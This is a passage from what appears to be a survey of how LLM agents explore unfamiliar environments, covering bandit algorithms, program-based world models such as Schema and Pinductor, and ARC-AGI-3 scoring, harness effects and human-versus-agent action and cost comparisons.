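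For a network with a single attention layer, they show that known low-regret algorithms are stationary points of both kinds of training. With ordinary regret, the stationary point is a rule that gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−k × its total past loss), where k is around 1/√T and T is the number of rounds. In a 100-round game, an action whose total loss is 10 higher than another's would get about 37% of the other's probability. A stationary point is only a place where training would stop, so this doesn't show that training gets there, or that a large language model would learn the same rule.

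### Does trained exploration carry over to new tasks?

Lee and colleagues report that their transformers handle tasks outside the range they were trained on and adapt to structure that was not specified. Park, Chen and colleagues find that the effects of their training carry over to different run lengths, numbers of actions, kinds of reward and verbal descriptions. Both results are encouraging, but changing a bandit's description from advertisements to buttons does not change the underlying problem. Neither result shows that an agent trained on bandits would search an unfamiliar website more sensibly.

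Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, test transfer within a family of tasks. A machine has ten energy levels, and at each step the agent either charges it or puts it to work. Work earns more at higher levels. The chance that an action changes the level varies from task to task. They fine-tuned an LLM on optimal play in 3,200 such tasks. In each new task, the model first saw two runs of optimal play and then acted. The table shows how far its reward fell short of the best possible.

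| Steps per run | Random play | Same LLM without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

The gaps stayed low even when actions were less reliable than in any training task. A decision-pretrained transformer trained on the same number of tasks had a gap of 43% at 15 steps, no better than the LLM without fine-tuning. Starting from a language model evidently helped, even though the task has little to do with language.

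But this agent doesn't have to explore, because it already has two optimal runs to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these with random runs, the gap at five steps rose from 3% to around 20%. An agent in an unknown environment is closer to the agent with random runs, since its early record consists of its own mistakes.

### Do stronger models still need an explicit algorithm?

Arumugam and Griffiths argue that designers should build on exploration methods with a track record rather than rely on a model to find its own. Their best evidence is that a simpler agent didn't significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even though it used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. An explicit design also records the agent's beliefs in readable text, so people can see whether it failed because it ruled out the truth or because it planned badly. A model that learns to copy an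 algorithm may learn to use it only on the kinds of problem where the algorithm already worked.

However, an algorithm built from LLMs works only as well as the LLMs in it. Posterior sampling did not keep GPT-4o from failing in a river environment with three states, or o1-mini in one with four. Someone must also write initial beliefs that include the truth, which is hardest in the unfamiliar environments where exploration matters most. Meanwhile, unaided models have improved a great deal, and the strongest ones in the previous section's tests searched small simulated worlds almost completely.

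If explicit algorithms only make up for weak models, their advantage should shrink as models improve. The one relevant comparison had mixed results. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-4o, the agent that keeps its whole history in the prompt improved significantly on the lock, while the posterior sampling agent improved significantly in Wordle. That comparison included no models from 2026, and *DORA Explorer* and *Calibrate-Then-Act* tested only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

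Explicit help is most justified for choosing the most informative test, where recent models are still weak. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that a model may need reliable estimates more than instructions for using them. But such estimates closed only part of the gap for the previous section's chemistry models, so they may not be enough on their own. An agent that can write and run programs can also write the algorithm itself and leave the counting and random draws to code.

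## How can prior knowledge and a world model save interactions?

An agent that can write programs can write one that predicts the effects of its actions. This program is a world model, and the agent can use it to test plans without acting in the environment. An LLM agent can base the first version on prior knowledge, for example of keys, doors and fuel gauges, and then correct it.

### Learning Atari games from scratch

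An agent without prior knowledge may need a lot of experience. In deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks learn by trial and error, the standard training run for an Atari game used to be 200 million frames. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, so it had 50 million interactions, or about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed. A benchmark introduced in 2019 allows only 100,000 interactions per game, a little under two hours of play.

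Learned world models account for much of the progress since then. The idea goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model of the environment, then also learns from steps it simulates with the model. With ten simulated steps for each real one, 100,000 interactions provide a million extra training steps. EfficientZero, from 2021, learns to predict rewards and the value of future positions, and searches through these predictions before each move. With 100,000 interactions per game, its median score was 109% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play scores 0. DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences of events that a neural world model generates.

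Simulated steps only help an agent make better use of evidence it already has. These agents begin each game knowing nothing about ladders or enemies, while people know a lot about both. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that human players took much longer to finish a simple platform game when its objects looked like meaningless patches.

### Writing the rules as a program

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish two ways to get a world model from an LLM. The LLM can predict the next state itself, as it does in RAFA, or it can write a program that makes the predictions. A program is cheap to run, and the agent can check it against everything it has observed. A typical program-writing agent works as follows:

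1. The LLM proposes a program that predicts the result of each action.
2. Software runs the program on every recorded interaction and lists the wrong predictions.
3. The LLM repairs the program, and the software checks the whole record again.
4. A search inside the program looks for actions that lead to the goal.
5. The agent carries out the plan. If several programs fit the record, it can first take an action for which they predict different results.

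A DiG-bench game called P-3 shows how much the choice of action in the last step matters. The player has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. Suppose the game accepted "a" and rejected "b", "c", "d" and "ab". At least six rules fit these results, and the table shows which further strings each would accept.

| Candidate rule | ba | aa | aba | ac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
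| Ends in a | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Starts and ends in a | no | yes | yes | no |
| Has more a's than b's | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Has an a and no b | no | yes | no | yes |
| Has only a's | no | yes | no | no |
| Is exactly "a" | no | no | no | no |

Testing "aba" eliminates three rules whatever the answer. The game accepts it, which leaves the first three. Of these, only "more a's than b's" allows "ac", and the game accepts that too, so only that rule remains after two tests. If the agent had tested "ba" and "aa" instead, each answer would have eliminated just one rule, leaving four.

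The true rule might not be on the agent's list, so it makes sense to keep testing for a while. In a run that Zeng and colleagues recorded, the agent tested twelve strings on this level, three of them after it had written the correct rule into its program. It then classified all eight quiz strings correctly. The player can't lose a life on practice strings, but the agent types them one character at a time, so most take several interactions.

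Infinitely many programs fit any finite record, including one that just lists the results so far. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore rewrites its program in simpler terms as well as checking it. (ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.) WorldCoder, an agent from 2024, also favours programs in which some plan leads to a reward, which applies the optimism of algorithms like UCRL2 to code.

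### Schema's state and rules

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, gives an LLM a workspace for its program and tools for checking it, planning with it and executing plans. The LLM decides when to use each tool. Its program usually has two parts. One turns raw observations into a state, which contains objects, their properties and anything from earlier steps that still matters. The other consists of rules for how actions change that state. The harness runs the whole program P through a single interface:

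(predicted next observation, next internal state) = P(internal state, current observation, action)

A prediction can be wrong because of the rule or because of the state it is applied to. In a game called AR25, the arrow keys move whichever piece is selected, but a target can hide the marker that shows the selection. No rule about the arrow keys will then predict the result correctly unless the state includes an inference about which piece is selected.

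westurner, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes an analogy from Schema's first announcement in July 2026. When an experiment failed to detect the aether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, Lorentz kept the aether and added rules to explain the result. Einstein removed the aether from the state and got simpler rules.

To plan, the agent picks a target inside the program, which can be the end of the level, a point on the way or a situation that would test an uncertain rule. On one level of the game LS20, the search expanded 2,496 simulated positions and found a 15-step plan without taking any real actions. The harness then executes the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the LLM.

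### What Schema achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The score combines levels completed with action efficiency relative to first-time human players. They compared Schema with the same models running in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which also let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Score in coding tool | Score in Schema | Games completed in Schema |
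|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |

With Fable 5, Schema completed all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, 57% of the human total. But these games are public, so the harness's designers could study them while they worked.

The table reports each model separately, but the July announcement that westurner quotes gave combined scores of 99% for Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 and 95.35% for Sol at two effort levels. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Fable 5 replayed any game on which it scored below 80. Sol played every game at extra-high effort and replayed those below 80 at maximum effort. In both cases, the higher score counted for each replayed game.

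This rule leaves the actions in the discarded attempt out of the efficiency score. Applying it to the separate results in the table would raise Opus 4.8's average from 86.1% to 96.8%. Fable 5 scored higher than that by itself, so Schema's best result doesn't depend on the rule.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time. They tested each version with Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

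| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No checks against the record | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checks while executing a plan | 52.4% |

The recorded runs show how each part can save actions. In AR25, the version that didn't check its program against the record revised the program to fix a problem on level 3. The revised program got only one of sixteen recorded moves from level 1 right, while the old one had got all sixteen right. On an LS20 level with refuelling stations that work only once, the version without checks during execution assumed it could reuse them. The first of its 43 planned actions showed that a used station disappears, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of fuel.

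The size of each effect is uncertain. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 with full Schema averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this test. The limit of 2,000 actions can't explain the difference, because in the main experiment the agent cleared all the levels it would clear in each of these games within 1,000 actions. If the difference is due to chance, then chance alone can produce differences about as large as most of the effects in the table.

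A later comparison of four versions of a program-writing agent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games also found smaller effects than its designers expected. With GPT-5.5, an agent that kept its theory in plain text did better than one that had to write a program without a fixed procedure for checking it. A version that added exact checks against the record and prompts to simplify the program always came first, though sometimes only narrowly. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level with 41% fewer actions than people, and the version with checks used less than half as many as people. The strongest models may therefore not need a program, at least in games of this size.

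In larger worlds, a program can also preserve what the agent has learned. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms. Some have ice, and a player who steps on it slides until something stops them. Schema, running GPT-6 Astra, wrote the sliding rule into its program after about 2,600 actions and confirmed it with nine more tests. Almost 25,000 actions later, the agent entered another icy room. By then the harness had shortened the model's history at least 35 times, but the rule was still in the program. After the agent added the new room's layout to the program, a search found a 38-step route to a gem, and every step went as predicted.

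On DiG-bench, Schema helped most when the model reasoned less. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.

### When part of the state is hidden

If the environment is random or hides part of its state, even a correct program won't necessarily match every observation exactly. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, which is designed for such environments. An LLM receives a description of the task, a list of the kinds of things a state can contain, and ten recorded attempts that the researchers selected as informative. It then writes code for the possible starting states, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards.

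Pinductor never learns the true state, so it scores a program by how well it explains what the agent saw. It simulates many possible hidden states, called *particles*, and weights each one by how closely its predicted observation matches the real one:

weight of a particle ∝ e^(−d/κ)

Here d is the distance between the two observations and κ sets the tolerance for errors. Suppose κ is 1 and there are only two particles, one that predicts the observation exactly and one whose prediction is at a distance of 2. The first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%.

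The LLM then revises the program using the program's score, its worst failures, and the situations in which the programs written so far disagree most about what happens next. These disagreements show which rules the data don't yet determine. Pinductor uses a version of UCB to choose which program to revise, treating the choice as a bandit problem in which each pull uses computation rather than interactions.

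Six and colleagues report that Pinductor is up to 330 times more sample-efficient than baselines such as DreamerV3. This ratio comes from the number of episodes each agent played, three for Pinductor and 1,000 for DreamerV3. After those episodes, Pinductor was ahead on two tasks, behind on two and within 0.06 points of average reward on the rest. Both agents also had the ten recorded attempts, and including them gives totals of 13 and 1,010 episodes, a ratio of about 78. The comparison doesn't show how early DreamerV3 reached its final performance.

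The LLM's prior knowledge was essential but not sufficient. When the LLM had only one attempt at writing the program, the agent succeeded in 8% of episodes on a task with lava and 5% on one with four rooms. With the full cycle of scoring and revision, it succeeded in 83% and 80%.

Performance fell when Six and colleagues withheld information about what things in the environment meant. They describe the decline as graceful but conclude that the method relies heavily on such information. Replacing the code's class names with generic ones had no detectable effect, so the useful clues probably came from elsewhere, such as the task description.

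General knowledge also can't supply facts specific to one environment. In a block-stacking task, Pinductor's average reward was 0.16, compared with 0.35 for a similar method that could see the hidden states after each episode. The recorded attempts didn't establish how the gripper behaves at the edge of the row, and Pinductor's own episodes didn't reliably correct the guess written into the program. The result also depended partly on chance, since the LLM returned a fully correct model of this task in only 36% of fifty identical requests.

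### Feedback in words

An explanation can save interactions even if the agent starts without a world model. Suppose a lock has a six-digit code, in which digits may repeat, and the agent tries codes until the lock opens. The number of attempts the agent needs depends on what it learns after each failure.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 1,000,000 |
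| The position of the first wrong digit | 55 |
| That position and the correct digit | 7 |
| The whole code | 2 |

In all four cases, the reward is the same, 0 for a failure and 1 for success. The savings come entirely from the words.

*Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu et al., 2025) analyses problems in which the agent never sees a reward and has to infer from verbal feedback how well it did. It measures difficulty with the *transfer eluder dimension*, an adaptation of the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions never determines how good the next one is. More informative feedback makes this dimension smaller, and the paper gives cases in which learning from language is exponentially faster than learning from rewards.

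The HELiX algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward. HELiX's regret bound depends on the transfer eluder dimension, and the algorithm did well in experiments where repeatedly prompting an LLM was unreliable.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can judge whether a hypothesis fits the feedback and the feedback favours the truth on average. The agent could need more attempts with a person who confidently gives the wrong digit than with one who only says "wrong".

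### Wrong priors and compounding errors

Prior knowledge can mislead an agent in practice as well as in theory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 game replays from these two models. The models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one or settled on a confident but wrong theory. The entropy-based bound on regret doesn't cover such cases. Checking a theory against the record helps only with errors that affect situations the agent has already been in.

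Small errors also add up over a long plan. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues cites a study in which language models that predicted the full next state were correct about 99% of the time in structured text environments such as ALFWorld. If errors are independent, a 30-step plan based on such predictions has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

In a program, by contrast, a correct rule holds however long the plan is, as on the 38-step route across the ice, but a wrong rule gives the wrong answer every time it applies. Planning can make this worse, because a search picks the plan that looks best, which may be one that depends on the error. The LS20 agent's plan, for example, would have worked only if it could refuel at a station it had already used up.

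Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions, either. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, show why with an agent that proposes several actions, predicts the immediate result of each and gives each result a cost from 0 to 100. It turns these costs into weights that favour the cheaper actions, and an LLM makes the final choice. They prove that

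regret of one step ≤ coverage gap + selection gap + 2ε + λ ln N

The coverage gap is how much worse the best proposed action is than the best possible one. The selection gap is how much worse the final choice is than the weighted average of the proposals. ε is the largest error in the estimated costs, N is the number of proposals, and λ, which Lu and colleagues set to 10, controls how evenly the agent spreads its weights.

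Suppose there are three proposals, the best is 30 points worse than the best possible action, and the selection gap is zero. With prediction errors of up to 5 points, the bound is 30 + 10 + 11 = 51. Perfect predictions would only reduce it to 41, because the best possible action still isn't among the proposals.

Experiments on household and science tasks are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues tested WorldEvolver, an agent whose world model uses past experience to improve its predictions. In four of six comparisons, it solved fewer tasks on the first try than ReAct, which has no separate world model. Their own agent, which has a similar memory for predictions but also uses experience to improve its proposals and final choices, beat ReAct in five of the six.

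### When a simpler algorithm learns faster

An LLM's knowledge helps little if the answer depends only on numbers. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do We Need LLMs?* by comparing LLM agents with LinUCB on contextual bandits for film recommendation. LinUCB is a version of UCB that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features and learns the weights for each arm.

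One LLM agent chose the arm directly. A second type asked the LLM several times to predict each arm's reward, then added a bonus that was larger when the predictions varied more, as UCB does for uncertainty. The table shows average cumulative regret over five runs. For the second type, it shows the better of two versions.

| What the reward depends on | LinUCB | LLM chooses directly | LLM predicts rewards | Random choice |
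|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, linearly | 36.6 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 256.2 |
| Numbers, through sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 297.5 |
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| An LLM's judgment of the text | 43.2 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 130.4 |

LinUCB assumes that the reward is linear, which is exactly right on the linear problem, so it only has to learn the weights. That assumption is a form of prior knowledge, and here it helped more than the LLM's pretraining. The LLM methods did better when the reward depended on language. The last row may overstate their performance because an LLM also produced the rewards, but the row above it doesn't have this problem.

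Based on these results, Berdica and colleagues recommend using an LLM if judging the reward requires understanding the text. If it's unclear whether it does, they recommend first converting the text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and running LinUCB on embeddings of different lengths. If short or medium-length embeddings already give nearly the accuracy of an LLM agent, the LLM isn't worth its cost. On several sets of real questions and customer complaints, numerical algorithms with embeddings often matched or beat the LLM agents.

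These tests used two small, old LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A frontier model might do better on the linear problem, perhaps by writing its own linear regression.

### The price in computation

A world model replaces some interactions with computation. For example, Lu and colleagues' agent makes a separate prediction for every action it considers, in addition to the model calls for proposing, evaluating and choosing. The LLM bandits that predict rewards need several answers from the LLM for each arm before every pull, while LinUCB needs only a little arithmetic.

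A program can be much cheaper because the agent writes it once and can then run it many times. While Schema's predictions hold, it executes a plan without calling the LLM again. On DiG-bench, Schema cost more than the basic harness on early levels but less on later ones. Averaged over all three reasoning-effort settings, it cost $3.40 per cleared level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness. On MazeBench, Schema had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions, while the same model in Codex had collected 23 for a similar token cost.

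Schema may still use more computation than necessary. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports on PRO-LONG, a method that keeps the full history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. At similar ARC-AGI-3 scores, PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness. Strands Agents uses the method in its own product, so it has an interest in the comparison.

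How much computation is worth using to save interactions depends on how much time or money each interaction takes. On one ARC-AGI-3 level, Schema needed 279 actions with a program and 1,219 with prose notes, a difference of 940. Those 940 actions would take very little time in a game, but more than two and a half years if each were a chemical reaction that ran overnight.

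## How many actions do frontier agents need compared with people?

On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that Zeng and colleagues used to test Schema, the strongest agents now need about half as many actions as a typical person who finishes the same level. In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Better models explain part of the improvement, and software that preserves a model's earlier reasoning explains much of the rest. There is much less evidence about action counts in ordinary software.

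### The games and the people who played them

The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its design, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers also avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers, so that recognising them wouldn't help. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. So that agents can't rely on luck, later levels had to remain unbeaten through a million steps of random play.

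An action is any command that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and internal retries don't count, so the measure ignores computation.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 as a semi-private set for testing models through their makers' servers, and another 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the private ones. Anyone can study the public games, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Semi-private scores are therefore much better evidence of how agents perform in unfamiliar environments.

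For the human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level but not return to a finished one. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, usually out of about ten.

Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means at least one person solved each game, not that most people can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

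### How the score works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), starts from a baseline for each level. ARC Prize sets this baseline at the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. For example, only two people finished the last level of the public game sp80, so the baseline is the higher of their two counts.

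If the baseline is h actions and the agent completes the level in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

In ARC Prize's example, a person takes 10 actions and the agent takes 20. The ratio is 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25%. An agent that takes 100 actions scores 1%, and one that doesn't complete the level scores 0. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, when completing it would score only 4%.

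Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent matches the baseline on the first four but takes twice as many actions on the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. If it failed the fifth level, it would score 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize changed two of these rules in April 2026. One change moved the baseline for each level from the second-best player's action count to the median player's. On at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether the shortest route remained possible, so under the old rule a lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone couldn't match. Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30 actions. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25% against the second-best player and 49% against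 the median.

The second change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an agent can make up for a slow level by being quick on others. A game's score still can't exceed 100%. (The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.) ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

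RHAE compares the agent with a human baseline, while regret compares it with someone who already knows the rules. Suppose that person could finish a level in 6 actions and the human baseline is 10. An agent that takes 20 actions has a regret of 14 and scores 25%, while one that takes 10 has a regret of 4 but scores 100%. ARC Prize also estimates the shortest solution to each game, although the score doesn't use it. The gap between this estimate and the best human first attempts shows how many extra actions people need for exploration.

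RHAE is also a ratio, while regret is a difference. Twenty wasted actions add 20 to the regret on any level, but they reduce the RHAE score to 11% on a level with a baseline of 10 actions and to 83% on one with a baseline of 200.

### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows semi-private scores. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The provider's harness manages the model's memory as the provider intended.

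| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
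| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

From October on, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores in the right-hand column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model. Faisal confirms that Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra used their providers' harnesses. Fable 5.2 and Carbon probably did too, since Fable's score in that column is far above its standard score.

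In March, the models were failing to finish levels at all. An agent that matches people on the first level of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or about 5%, for that game. If it did this in one game out of ten and scored zero in the rest, it would average 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May.

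The first large jump came with Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. According to The Decoder, it completed four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning.

Smaller models haven't caught up. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%.

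Because scores are capped, a score near 100% doesn't show how far an agent is ahead of people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore also compares action counts. With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand how a game works, they usually play within the human range of efficiency. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after agents could finish the games.

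The median here includes only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the average tester. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public set.

### How much of the gain came from memory?

OpenAI investigated Sol's low scores in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems in the standard harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans or inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

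Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the 175,000-character limit allows at most 42 frames at one character per cell. The human baseline averages over 90 actions per public level, based on totals that Zeng and colleagues report. A model could therefore lose the results of its first experiments before finishing the level.

OpenAI changed both settings, retaining the reasoning and replacing deletion with *compaction*, which summarises the conversation when it becomes too long. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a large effect too.

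| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

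GPT-6.2 Astra scored 34 points higher with memory preserved and no reasoning effort than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less to run. The harness can also change how models rank. Fable 5.2 leads Astra in the standard harness but trails it in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

Constantin (2026) objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The objection is right, but the title's conclusion goes too far, since Astra also led in the standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%. With similar memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3% even on the easier public games. Scores in the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and November, which that kind of memory can't explain.

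The memory settings also contain no advice about the games. In April, ARC Prize refused to use special harnesses for its official scores because their designers could build in knowledge of particular games. It cited one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. It also predicted that model makers would adopt the most general ideas from such harnesses. It now reports both kinds of official score, labelled separately.

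NVIDIA reports that its harness, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), completed all 183 levels of the public games with Claude Opus 5 in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. By Zeng and colleagues' totals, AVO used about 38% as many actions as people. VISTA, a harness whose interface partly inspired AVO's, took 7,542 actions with the same model. AVO began as a system for optimising code that runs on graphics chips. It has a memory that outlasts the model's context, and a supervisor that suggests a new direction when the agent stops making progress. Unlike Schema, it adds no special layer for writing the game's rules as a program.

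NVIDIA contrasts the 100% with ARC Prize's score of 30.2% for Opus 5 alone, but cautions that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The reasoning settings and test conditions also differed, and ARC Prize's score came from harder games. NVIDIA didn't test AVO without its memory, so it's unknown how much the memory helped.

Public scores can also reflect earlier practice. Agno, which makes agent software, separates its public-set runs into "cold" and "warm", which usually mean starting fresh and starting with something saved from before. Its 100% scores came from warm runs. In one cold run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 180 of the 183 levels in 9,422 actions and scored 96.15%.

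A weaker model can do well on hidden games with the right preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built for ARC Prize's offline competition with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agents tested ideas in short batches of actions and recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remained available when the model's context filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, far above the official scores of other small models. Frieder attributes this to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the files alone helped. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results, according to Faisal.

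### Is the comparison with people fair?

Squaring the ratio makes an inefficient agent look worse than it is. An agent that completes every level with three times as many actions as people scores 11%, close to the score of one that rarely completes anything. ARC Prize replies that without squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would get 50%, which wouldn't distinguish nearly human performance from much worse play. Squaring matters less for current frontier models if, as ARC Prize observed, they tend either to play efficiently or not to understand the game. It doesn't affect Astra's lead in action counts.

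A more serious problem is that the human players had little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. At the human baseline, a public game takes about 690 actions. If the candidate games were of similar length, people were acting more than once a second. Models had no information about how ARC Prize would score them either, but they could reason at length before each action. Astra's result shows that it needs fewer actions than people normally use, but people might also use far fewer if they were penalized for each action.

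People and models also differ in memory and tools. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness is right for comparing models with each other, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win with it. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember why they made their last move. However, a model can write notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad. Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of changes to two mechanisms.

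ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize doesn't treat these results as comparable with its human data, because the human testers couldn't run code. Astra's 51.7% comes from the provider's harness, without this sandbox.

The agents compare less well with people on cost. At maximum effort, Astra cost about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At the public set's completion rate, that comes to about $35 per finished game, so Astra cost around nine times as much. ARC Prize notes that most of the human fee pays for people's time, and that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. It argues that cost measures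 computation, while action efficiency measures how much experience an agent needs. If the semi-private games are about as long as the public ones, Astra uses roughly 350 fewer actions per game than people and costs about $300 more, or a little under a dollar per action saved.

The design of the games also reduces the number of actions needed to learn them. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and that they lack the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, unlike in a bandit, an agent never has to repeat a test to average out noise. A player can also restart a level after a bad experiment, and can be sure that every level has a solution. Low action counts under these conditions don't show that an agent would need few interactions where results are noisy or mistakes are permanent. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch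 ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas, which is a different question from how many interactions an agent needs.

### Ordinary computer tasks

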